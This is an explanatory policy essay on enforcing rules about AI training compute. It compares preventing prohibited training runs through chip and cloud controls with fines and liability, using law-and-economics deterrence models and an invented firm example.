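# Preventing or Punishing Prohibited AI Development: Two Ways to Enforce Rules on Computing Power

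## What compute is and which rules on it are to be enforced

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The most capable AI models need very large amounts of compute, so governments have begun to regulate AI partly through it. They restrict who may buy the chips and attach legal duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of compute. Some researchers and legislators would go further and ban the largest training runs or require a licence for them.

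A government can enforce rules on compute in two ways. It can make violations impossible or difficult, for instance by keeping chips from buyers it does not trust, or it can find violations afterwards and punish them. Which approach suits compute depends on the technology (how visible a training run is and how easily the resulting model spreads) and on the people who might break the rules, chiefly how much they have to lose.

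### Chips, training and weights

Current AI models are artificial neural networks. Each contains a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a program sets the weights by running large amounts of data through the network, measuring how far off the network's predictions are and adjusting the weights a little, many times over. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then refine it with narrower material or human ratings of its answers, which typically takes much less compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

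Training a model produces a file of weights, which can be copied like any other file. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running a model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while a large training cluster has tens of thousands. Most AI compute nonetheless went to inference when they wrote, because so many people use the same models.

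The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers first designed them to render images, and researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. An AI data centre connects thousands of them with fast networking and uses industrial cooling. By the same paper's calculation, one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips announced by Amazon's cloud division would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such data centres can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars.

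The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, formally defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measure a total, whereas the usual figure for a chip is its speed, in operations per second. A cluster that sustains 10^18 operations per second (a one followed by eighteen zeros) reaches a total of 10^25 after ten million seconds, just under four months. A cluster ten times as fast gets there in less than twelve days. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, implies a total of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

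### Why rules attach to compute

Compute is worth regulating only if it indicates something about what a model can do, and broadly it does. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute, data and size grow together. Developers have acted on these findings by using more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Particular skills are harder to predict than error. Early versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability then appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers, though for many purposes those answers are still wrong.

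Four properties make compute practical to regulate. Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs big buildings, building permits and a great deal of electricity. One estimate put the number of data centres above 100 megawatts at only about 140 in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up what each can do. It also comes from very few suppliers. In early 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU design market, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

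Data and algorithms are harder to control than compute because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. The United States government found in the 1970s that it could not keep people from the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. They rate the finished model low on detectability and medium on excludability, so a regulator who waits until the weights exist loses much of what made compute easy to govern.

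This is also why they want rules on development and not only on use. In most industries the state bars unsafe products from sale or makes the manufacturer pay for harm. But anyone who steals or downloads an AI model's weights can run a copy on modest hardware, and no inspector could reliably find every copy. Even a single use can do large-scale damage, for example if someone gets the design of a new pathogen from the model.

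Compute remains a rough proxy for dangerous capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. It cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^23 in three years, one sixteenth as much, so a threshold that isn't updated would gradually miss more models with the capabilities that motivated it. Developers can also shift compute from training to inference and let a smaller model work longer on each answer. Some dangerous models are small to begin with. When researchers set a drug-discovery tool to search for the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A compute threshold set for general-purpose models would not stop such work.

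### Rules in force and rules proposed

US export controls already require a licence to ship advanced GPUs to some 45 countries, and to supply them to companies headquartered in China and certain other states, wherever those companies operate (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the requirement to chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to such companies.

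Other laws impose duties based on the compute used for training rather than on the chips themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must also notify the AI Office, which supervises such models under the Act. The recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will, so notice can be due before training ends. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation.

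California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). It covers a developer as soon as the developer starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

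Enforcement depends on which compute counts towards the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, but both laws also count later stages such as fine-tuning, and the EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer who uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning crosses the EU threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

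New York and Illinois have enacted laws of the same type, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) use their title, *Trust but Verify*, to describe the Californian approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and public bodies check their claims. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's threshold makes a large training run illegal in itself. A developer breaks these rules by failing to notify, publish, report or take precautions. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California's legislation sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

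Prohibited runs are training runs that the rules forbid outright or forbid without a licence. So far, such rules are only proposals. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposed American law, would require developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training. Some scholars want a cap on training compute, with exceptions for a multinational safety consortium or for runs with strong evidence of safety. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further safety legislation, including safety and security standards.

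| Training compute | Rule | What follows above the line | Status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, mainly biological sequence data | US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, report and secure | Law |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports on training runs and safety tests | Revoked |
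| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety tests, audits, ability to shut the model down | Vetoed |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 (2025) | Incident reports and, for large developers, a published risk framework | Law |
| Upper tier of a multi-tier scheme | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) | Permit before training | Proposal |
| A cap above all other thresholds | Scholars' proposals | No training, with narrow exceptions | Proposal |

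### Who might break them

A domestic firm is the easiest violator to picture. Its offices, bank accounts and managers are within reach of the courts, and it buys or rents its chips openly. Its most likely offence is training without permission or understating how much compute it used.

A foreign buyer can break a country's rule without entering that country, by ordering chips through an intermediary or renting them remotely. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 is aimed primarily at companies in China and other restricted countries that rent American compute from data centres in third countries.

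Criminal groups would struggle to assemble a cluster that large and seem more likely to steal the weights of a finished model. Sastry and colleagues name criminal enterprises and hostile states as the likely thieves, and note that both are hard to monitor and less constrained by legal penalties. A state can also build its own data centres, put them underground, or shelter a company that trains models on its behalf.

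### A standing example

The following case is invented, and its numbers describe no real firm or statute. They stay fixed wherever the example returns.

Suppose a country requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. A firm there has assets of $2 billion and a yearly turnover of $1 billion, and it would gain $500 million from an unlicensed five-month run. To pass 10^25 FLOP in that time, its chips must together sustain nearly 8 × 10^17 operations a second. The finished model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm (probability times size) is $1 billion.

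The licence requirement makes this rule stricter than either of the threshold laws now in force. If the run ended just above 10^25 FLOP, the firm would have to give notice and take various precautions under the AI Act, but it could go ahead. SB 53 would not apply because the run is far below 10^26 FLOP, even though the firm's turnover is above the Californian revenue threshold.

Without a rule, the firm will train the model, because it keeps the $500 million while other people bear nearly all of the risk. Even if the firm's gain counts as a gain to society, the run has an expected net cost of $500 million, which is the reason for the rule. In 99 cases out of 100 the model does no harm, so a regulator who catches the firm will usually be dealing with a company that has hurt nobody. In the remaining case, the damage is fifty times the value of everything the firm owns.

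## Three moments at which enforcement can act

A regulator could keep the firm in the example from getting its chips, fine it for training without a licence, or make it pay if the model does damage. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, treats the choice between such methods as largely a matter of timing. The state can step in before an act, after the act whether or not harm follows, or only after harm. Shavell had outlined this scheme in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993).

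Intervention before the act is prevention, which usually takes force or a physical barrier. Shavell's recurring example is a fence around a reservoir, which keeps people from polluting the water whatever they intend and however little they fear a fine. Intervention after the act is an act-based sanction, such as a fine for a hotel that operates without the required sprinklers, even if it never has a fire. Intervention after harm is a harm-based sanction, under which the hotel pays only once a fire has hurt someone. Unlike the fence, both sanctions leave the owner able to break the rule, so they deter only an owner who expects the penalty to outweigh the gain.

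If the act is a prohibited training run, the main compute measures fall into place as follows.

| Measure | Moment | Effect on the developer | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip denial | Before the act | Has no hardware for the run | Chip makers, exporters, customs |
| Cloud refusal | Before the act | Has no rented capacity for the run | Cloud providers |
| Hardware limits | Before the act | Has chips that cannot do the prohibited work | Chip makers |
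| Fine for an unlicensed run | After the act | Pays, harm or no harm | Regulators and courts |
| Liability for damage | After harm | Pays only if the model does damage | Victims and courts |

### Measures that are hard to place

Suppose the regulator learns of the firm's five-month run in the third month and has the chips switched off. Unlicensed training has already begun, so in one sense the regulator is acting after the violation. Shavell notes that his scheme assumes a single act. When there are several, prevention can mean stopping a later act because of an earlier one, as when police take a gun from someone who is brandishing it. Starting the run is like brandishing the gun, and finishing it is like firing. Switching off the chips therefore counts as preventing the finished model, but it requires timely detection, which means discovering the run early enough to stop it or to secure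 the weights before they spread. The firm also loses three months of chip time, so the prospect of a switch-off deters a little as well.

The wording of the rule can determine whether a regulator may act during the run. If the run would end just above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the firm has used about 6 × 10^24 after three months at a steady pace. Under a rule that forbids only exceeding the threshold, the firm has not yet committed a violation, and a regulator who may act only on completed violations would have to wait until the weights exist. California's SB 53 avoids this problem for its own duties because the law's coverage begins when the run starts.

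Now suppose the firm finished its run undisturbed and the regulator responds by barring it from buying chips for two years. The bar is an act-based sanction because it follows a past act and costs the firm money. It may also keep the firm from training another model during those two years. *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law* (Van den Bergh and Visscher, 2008) makes the same point about detention, which punishes an old crime and prevents new ones in the meantime. But if the firm already owns enough chips for a second run, the bar prevents nothing, though it may still hurt the firm. If the firm had no plans to buy chips, the bar neither hurts it nor prevents a run.

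If a licence requirement is backed only by fines, a firm can skip the application and start training. Van den Bergh and Visscher illustrate the difference between prevention and act-based sanctions with a Dutch bill that would let mayors ban known football hooligans from an area. The ban is preventive if the police physically keep the hooligans out, but a fine for ignoring it is an act-based sanction. By that test, a licence requirement backed only by fines is an act-based sanction, even though the firm must apply before it trains. It would become prevention if chip sellers and cloud providers had to see the licence before supplying the firm, or if officials could lock the data centre. Shavell counts the refusal to authorise a nuclear plant as prevention, but he has in mind an authority that can lock the plant's doors. Even when backed only by fines, a licence requirement lets a firm that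 means to obey find out whether the regulator accepts its training run before any weights exist.

Chip tracking tells the seller or the state where chips are. It belongs to none of the three moments and prevents nothing by itself. If a regulator learns that a thousand chips have moved to a forbidden country, the effect depends on what comes next: a fine for the reseller, a refusal of further shipments, or a command that disables the chips. Van den Bergh and Visscher describe how a monitoring technology can shift enforcement to an earlier moment. Football authorities once responded only after hooligans had injured someone or wrecked the seats. Surveillance cameras let them react to misconduct sooner, and face recognition at the gate could keep known offenders out altogether. Chip tracking, like the cameras, allows an earlier response, but it can help prevent violations only if someone can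 act on the signal in time.

### An export ban works on two parties

For a foreign developer, an export ban is prevention in the full sense, because the developer cannot train on chips that never arrive, whether or not it fears penalties. The exporter, however, has the chips and could ship them. It is deterred mostly by the penalty for selling without a licence, which is an act-based sanction on the sale itself. The state physically stops the exporter only when customs officers seize the shipment.

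Refusal by cloud providers works the same way, since providers turn away unlicensed customers largely because they would be penalized for serving them. A rule requiring manufacturers to build limits into their chips also relies on sanctions, but only until the chips leave the factory. After that, the limits work without anyone's cooperation unless someone removes them.

Prevention at one point thus often depends on sanctions at another, and it can be no more reliable than those sanctions. This arrangement makes sense if the supplier is easier to deter than the developer. A large chip maker has a great deal to lose, trades openly and gains little from any one doubtful order. Vicarious liability is a similar arrangement, in which an employer answers for harm that an employee could not pay for. According to Van den Bergh and Visscher, this can work if the employer has enough assets and some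 means of influencing the employee, but it brings the cost of supervision. For a chip seller or cloud provider, much of that cost lies in know-your-customer checks, which establish who the customer is before supply. A new reseller set up to handle a single order has neither the assets nor the means of influence. If the chips pass through such a company, the foreign developer's access depends on how well the law deters a reseller with little to lose.

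### Shavell's grounds for acting early or late

Shavell measures success by the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement. Blocking a training run that would have done no harm therefore counts as a loss. By this measure, the best moment to act depends on who knows more about the danger, how effective sanctions are, and how much each method costs.

The less the state knows about a danger compared with the people who create it, the later it should act. Officials may have no idea how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire, but they can see when someone has. If they cannot tell which people carrying guns will threaten somebody, it may be better to punish those who do than to ban carrying guns. When the state knows more than the people who create the danger, it should act earlier. The threat of a penalty for causing cancer does little to deter someone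 who doesn't know that an insecticide is carcinogenic, though the state could also tell him.

Developers know more than regulators about their data, methods and plans, which is a reason to wait. But before a run, even the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do. Waiting provides more information, first from tests of the finished model and eventually from whether the model causes harm. In the example, 99 models out of 100 do no damage, so the absence of harm is weak evidence that the run was worth the risk.

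Chip denial resembles the ban on carrying guns because it prevents everything the buyer might do with the chips, including running existing models. Shavell suggests that safety regulators limit this problem by regulating only what they can judge and check. For example, they require hotels to install sprinklers but do not usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in the basement. Like a sprinkler, a compute total is easy to check, but it is a much rougher guide to danger.

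According to Van den Bergh and Visscher, harm-based sanctions can work on someone who understands the danger, and act-based sanctions can work on someone who knows only that the act is forbidden. For someone who knows neither, prevention is the only option. A company able to carry out a five-month training run can also afford lawyers and will know the rule, so the case for prevention against it has to rest on the weakness of sanctions rather than on the company's ignorance.

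Sanctions are weak when violators are hard to catch or have little to lose. If the police would struggle to catch people who pollute the reservoir, the fence may be the best remedy. Shavell shows with an example why harm-based sanctions fail sooner than act-based ones. An act gives a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100. Liability for the harm deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. A certain fine of 100 for the act deters him if he has just 50 to lose.

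The firm in the example has at most $2 billion to lose, and 1% of that is $20 million. That is far below its gain of $500 million, so liability will not stop it. A fine of more than $500 million would stop it if the fine were certain, and the firm could pay that much, but the regulator first has to discover the run. Even certain punishment would not deter some violators. Van den Bergh and Visscher give the example of the suicide bomber, against whom prevention is the only real option. Fines would also not work against a foreign government that trains a model in its own data centre, because no outside court can collect them.

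The cheapest moment to enforce a rule depends on the activity. A fence around a reservoir may cost much less than police posted along the shore. An officer in every car could stop each bad turn before it happened, but that would be far too expensive, so states punish bad driving instead. Harm-based sanctions save money because most dangerous acts hurt nobody and so never reach a court. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge all risky behaviour, and not only the accidents it causes, they would face at least a thousand times as many cases.

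That objection to early action is weak for very large training runs. Few organisations can attempt one, and according to the 2023 estimate, there were few enough very large data centres for an inspectorate to visit them all. Controlling chip sales is more burdensome, because chips are small and easy to resell, and checks meant to catch suspicious buyers also delay honest ones.

Looking for violations can even be cheaper than looking for harm. Van den Bergh and Visscher report an example from the economist Innes in which taking care costs a firm 20 and removes all risk, while carelessness brings a 40% chance of harm. The highest possible sanction is 100, and each check costs the government 20. A government that checks for harm must check half the time to make care worthwhile, at an average cost of 10. If it checks for carelessness, it needs to check only a fifth of the time, at an average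 cost of 4, because it can also punish careless firms that caused no harm. The result assumes that the government imposes the highest sanction in both cases and that harm is as expensive to discover as carelessness. Van den Bergh and Visscher doubt that these assumptions hold widely. With AI, the cost of discovering harm could be very different from the cost of discovering a violation. Damage of $100 billion would be obvious without an inspection, although tracing it to a particular model could be difficult.

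Shavell's scheme also covers who initiates enforcement. Victims are well placed to do it after a car accident, because they usually know who hit them. Outsiders can't enter a nuclear plant or judge its design, so public agencies have to check it. Training runs are more like the nuclear plant than the car accident. Shavell adds that people inside organisations often know about violations and recommends larger rewards for those who report them.

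### Galle's case for early regulation and Logue's reply

Legal scholars have debated timing as a question of "ex ante" versus "ex post" regulation. In *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015), Brian Galle opposes what he sees as a consensus for ex post regulation, which rests on the idea that the government knows much more once the activity is over. He accepts that waiting yields useful information when regulated parties differ from one another, but thinks the social cost can be prohibitive, especially when the firms that cause harm have limited liability. Kyle Logue, in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016), denies that this consensus exists. He thinks ex post regulation has advantages under particular conditions, and that a combination is often best.

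"Ex ante" covers more in this exchange than prevention does in Shavell's scheme. It includes a tax that the maker of a dangerous product pays before anyone is hurt, and it would include a fine for an unlicensed run. Galle's argument is therefore against relying on liability, and it supports act-based fines as much as chip denial. Logue also points out that Galle is really writing about financial incentives. To set a tax, a regulator must know how much harm firms cause, but to impose a ban it must also know what they should do. Logue accepts bans for products and activities that are too dangerous under any circumstances.

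Galle's first premise is that raising a penalty above what a firm owns does not deter it further. In an illustration from The Regulatory Review, an online publication that summarised his article, a penalty of $100 million deters a company with $10 million in assets no more than a penalty of $11 million. Logue agrees and proposes compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would cover the harm and charge a premium that reflects the risk, so the firm would pay before any harm occurred instead of afterwards. Logue acknowledges that insurers would also become gatekeepers, since a firm that nobody will insure could not operate. The firm in the example would need $100 billion of cover. A premium equal to the expected harm would cost it $1 billion, twice what it stands to gain, so an insured firm would drop the run. But a firm willing to train without a licence may also train without insurance,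 and the state would have to enforce the insurance requirement by one of the same methods.

Managers may also disregard a penalty that will arrive after they have left the company. Logue calls this a serious limitation and again proposes insurance, because the premium is due while they are still in charge. Galle doubts that insurers would make managers more careful, because commercial lenders also lose money when a large judgment bankrupts a borrower, yet they do little to make borrowers behave more safely. Logue answers that lawsuits are a small part of a lender's risk but the whole of a liability insurer's business. Managers may disregard act-based fines for the same reason if the regulator discovers the run only years later.

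Logue adds that some people, such as ordinary drivers or a couple running a small hotel, misjudge risks, and that early rules suit them because the regulator knows more than they do. He thinks the case for late penalties is relatively strong when the regulated firms are sophisticated, know their risks better than the government does and have the assets to pay for the harm. The firm in the example may well be sophisticated, but it could pay only a fiftieth of the damage.

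Galle assumes that companies lobby to have penalties reduced or dropped before they fall due, and so do not take the original threat seriously. Logue's remedy is a permanent compensation scheme that pays victims once they prove harm, without a new vote by lawmakers. American workers' compensation and the federal vaccine injury programme work this way, and the people they protect form an interest group that can resist the companies' lobbying. This remedy is weaker for compute rules, because an unlicensed run that has hurt nobody leaves no victims to defend the fine. Early rules can also be blocked or reversed through politics, as the veto of SB 1047 and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 show.

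The last premise concerns accuracy. A regulator who sets one charge in advance for all firms overcharges the safe ones and undercharges the dangerous ones. Galle replies that sorting firms into a few categories removes most of the error. According to The Regulatory Review, two or three categories can reduce the inefficiency by up to 90%, and Logue cites a simulation of Galle's in which three prices caused a quarter of the loss that a single price did. Logue warns that sorting can make matters worse if dangerous firms pass themselves off as safe. He also argues that insurers already sort customers into risk groups, and that they have better accident data than regulators and a profit motive to sort accurately.

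Compute thresholds are roughly this kind of category. The thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP sort developers by a crude indicator of risk, and a developer that understates its compute ends up in the wrong group. Logue's confidence in insurers does not apply well to AI, because motor insurers can set premiums from a long record of accidents, but no insurer has a record of $100 billion losses caused by AI models.

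Both Galle and Logue assume that the state is better informed after the harm. Courts can still get cases wrong, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give this as a separate reason to set standards early, because unpredictable lawsuits deter firms from useful activity, including innovation. If the state first assesses how risky firms are and sets safety standards to match, compliance could reduce a firm's later penalties or, in some situations, rule out liability. Shavell defends the common legal rule that compliance does not generally protect a firm from liability, because regulators cannot specify every worthwhile precaution and liability gives firms a reason to take the others. On his view, a licensed developer could still owe damages if its model caused the $100 billion of harm.

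## How deterrence depends on detection and penalties

A firm that trains without a licence may escape a fine, because the regulator may not discover the run or be able to prove it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, therefore compares the firm's gain with the expected sanction, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A risk-neutral party, meaning one that cares only about average outcomes, breaks the rule when its gain is larger than the expected sanction.

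With g for the gain, f for the fine and p for the chance of punishment, a fine deters if

p × f > g, which is the same as f > g/p.

The firm in the standing example gains $500 million from a prohibited run. If its chance of punishment is 50%, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. At 80%, a fine above $625 million is enough. At 25%, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, which is everything the firm owns. The 50% is an assumption for the arithmetic, not an estimate of how likely a regulator is to find such a run.

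The chance of punishment is also lower than the chance of discovery. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin breaks the chance of punishment down into the chances of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sanction, each depending on the one before. If the regulator discovers 80% of unlicensed runs, prosecutes 90% of those, and wins and collects a fine in 70% of the prosecutions, the chance of punishment is about 50%.

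Delay weakens a fine further, because money due later costs less today. If the firm can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1 billion fine due in five years costs it about $620 million now. If the chance of punishment is 50% either way, the delayed fine would have to be more than $1.6 billion to deter as much as an immediate fine of $1 billion.

The required fine is lower if a regulator who catches the firm can also keep it from profiting from the model. The firm then makes $500 million half the time and pays the fine the other half, so any fine above $500 million deters it. This works only if the regulator acts before the firm has earned the money or copies of the weights have spread.

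### Basing the fine on the harm

So far the fine depends on the violator's gain, but economists more often start from the harm. If h is the harm and p is fixed, the optimal fine is h/p, according to Polinsky and Shavell (2008) in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for a dictionary of economics. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. Jeremy Bentham noted essentially the same formula in 1789. If collecting the fine costs the state an amount k, the fine should be h/p + k. k isn't divided by p because the state pays it only in the cases it punishes.

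For an act-based fine, h is the expected harm, which is $1 billion in the example. If the chance of punishment, p, is 50%, h/p is $2 billion, twice the smallest fine that deters the firm.

Setting a penalty above the minimum needed to deter protects against underestimating the gain. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If a court takes away only what it thinks he gained, and its estimate is $950, he still makes $50 and has a reason to do it. Likewise, a regulator who believed that the training run was worth $400 million might set the fine at $850 million. The expected fine would be $425 million, which is less than the run is actually worth to the firm, so the firm would train.

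A harm-based fine avoids this problem, but the regulator must then estimate the harm from a model that has not hurt anyone. Suppose it put the chance of the $100 billion disaster at 0.4% instead of 1%. Expected harm would be $400 million, the fine (h/p) would be $800 million, and the firm would again train the model. Both the gain and the harm are hard to estimate, but the regulator can find some evidence of the gain in business plans and investor presentations, while the chance of an unprecedented disaster is a matter of judgment.

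Setting the fine too high is less of a problem under a licence rule than under an ordinary charge for harm. When people must pay for all the harm they do, a charge greater than the harm discourages acts whose benefits exceed their harm. Under a licence rule, a firm that holds a licence or stays below the threshold owes nothing, however large the fine. Shavell makes the same point about liability that falls only on undesirable acts. The argument assumes that the regulator licenses the runs that should be allowed and that courts don't fine the wrong firms.

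### Becker's argument for large fines and rare detection

A regulator can reach the same expected fine by catching many violators and fining them moderately or by catching few and fining them heavily. Inspectors cost money, while a fine mostly transfers money between parties. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) looks for the combination that minimises society's total loss, which is the damage from offences plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders.

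If offenders are risk-neutral, a regulator can halve the chance of punishment and double the fine without changing anyone's behaviour. For example, it could replace a 50% chance of paying $1 billion with a 25% chance of paying $2 billion, and save the salaries of half its inspectors. The same reasoning applies to the new combination, so the regulator should keep raising the fine and lowering the chance of detection until the fine equals everything the firm has. If the firm has only $2 billion, the regulator has to stop there.

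Polinsky and Shavell add that the expected fine should be somewhat below the harm. Suppose the harm is $1 billion and the regulator cuts inspections until the expected fine is $900 million. The only additional violators are firms that gain between $900 million and $1 billion, so society loses at most $100 million on each and saves the cost of the inspections that were cut. The firm in the example, which would gain $500 million, still obeys.

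Becker did not think extremely rare punishment was always best. He cited estimates from American state data on seven serious crimes, in which the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the size of the punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. A rare, heavy punishment deters such people less than a frequent, light one with the same average punishment, so the best policy for them combines a substantial chance of punishment with a limited penalty. He also observed that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishment with a low chance of capture, and suggested this was because of pressure to save money on police.

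Most people probably dislike risk, at least when they could lose a lot. Shavell compares a 20% chance of losing $1,000 with a 40% chance of losing $500. The average loss is $200 either way, but a risk-averse person fears the first more. Rare, large fines therefore deter such people especially well. But they also expose anyone who still commits the act to worry and occasional ruin, including people whose gain exceeds the harm. Polinsky and Shavell count this burden as a loss to society and conclude that the best fine may be well below the maximum. This objection to large fines is fairly weak for a ban on training runs that nobody should carry out, because a firm that obeys the ban faces no fine unless the court makes a mistake.

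Mistakes are a bigger problem. Polinsky and Shavell let courts acquit some guilty parties and convict some innocent ones. Both errors weaken deterrence, the second because obeying the law no longer guarantees safety. If a is the share of guilty firms that a court acquits and c the share of innocent firms it convicts, the condition for deterrence becomes

(1 − a − c) × p × f > g.

If both error rates are 10%, and the firm still has a 50% chance of being investigated whether or not it broke the rule, the fine has to exceed $1.25 billion instead of $1 billion. Becker's cheaper combination no longer deters the firm. A 25% chance of a $2 billion fine, multiplied by 0.8 to account for the errors, gives $400 million, which is less than the gain from breaking the rule, and the firm can't pay a larger fine. Under that combination, one in forty firms that obey the rule would also be wrongly convicted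 and lose everything.

Such errors are plausible because a developer and a regulator may disagree about which stages of training count towards the compute total. A cautious firm facing a ruinous fine might stop at 7 × 10^24 FLOP to stay well below a 10^25 threshold, and society would lose the benefit of lawful runs. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Craswell and Calfee on this kind of excessive caution.

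Uniformly large fines also remove any reason to choose the lesser offence. If kidnapping carries the highest possible penalty, a kidnapper faces no further punishment for killing the victim. Similarly, if every unlicensed training run carried a $2 billion fine, a firm that had already decided to train at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would face no larger fine for going to 10^26. Economists call the remedy marginal deterrence, and it usually means fines that rise with the harm. Fines for smaller violations may then be too low to prevent them. Instead of raising fines with the harm, the regulator can look harder for larger runs, which should also be easier to notice because they need more chips and electricity.

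Another reason for fines to rise with harm is that one inspection may reveal many kinds of violation. A police officer at the roadside sees both litterers and drivers who ignore red lights. An inspector in a data centre might find an unlicensed run, an understated compute total or poor security for the weights. The regulator can't choose a separate chance of detection for each, so it can't save money by detecting minor violations less often. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for each violation is then the harm divided by the chance of detection (h/p), up to whatever the violator can pay.

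Finally, a very large penalty can reduce the chance that anyone imposes it. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. The firm in the example has probably hurt nobody, and a $2 billion fine would fall on shareholders and perhaps customers who knew nothing of the run. If these facts make a court less willing to impose the fine, raising f lowers p, and the expected fine may not rise.

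### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

A regulator can spend less on detection, without imposing Becker's enormous fines, by reducing the fine for violators who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this need not weaken deterrence, because the reduced fine only has to be slightly below the expected fine for not reporting.

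Suppose the fine for an unlicensed run is $1.2 billion and the chance of punishment is 50%, so the expected fine is $600 million. That deters the firm in the example, but a second firm that would gain $700 million trains anyway. If the regulator lowers the fine to $599 million for any firm that reports its own unlicensed run, the second firm will report. The first firm is still better off not training, and the regulator no longer has to find the second firm or prove the violation.

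In Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting lets inspectors check only those who have reported nothing, instead of drawing their checks from the whole population. Some inspection is then always worth its cost, whereas without self-reporting it may be so expensive that the best policy is to do none. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

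Polinsky and Shavell add that early notice can limit the damage, as it does after an oil spill. This advantage may matter more for AI. A firm that reports in the second month of a five-month run gives the regulator time to stop it. But if the reduction is the same whenever the firm reports, the firm has no reason to report early. If the regulator cut the fine to $450 million for early reports, the first firm might be tempted to train, report and keep $50 million. A larger reduction is safe only if the firm also has to stop the run or give up the model.

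Self-reporting can reduce the number of inspections but can't replace them. If the chance of punishment were 10%, staying silent would cost the firm only $120 million on average, so it would not report itself if the fine for doing so were higher. If there were no chance of detection, it would not report at all.

Legislators can also penalise failure to report. Kaplow and Shavell point to the American law on hazardous waste, under which failing to report a release can bring fines or imprisonment, apart from any penalty for the release itself. California's SB 53 takes a milder approach to AI, imposing a civil penalty on large developers that fail to report a critical safety incident.

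### Penalties in current law

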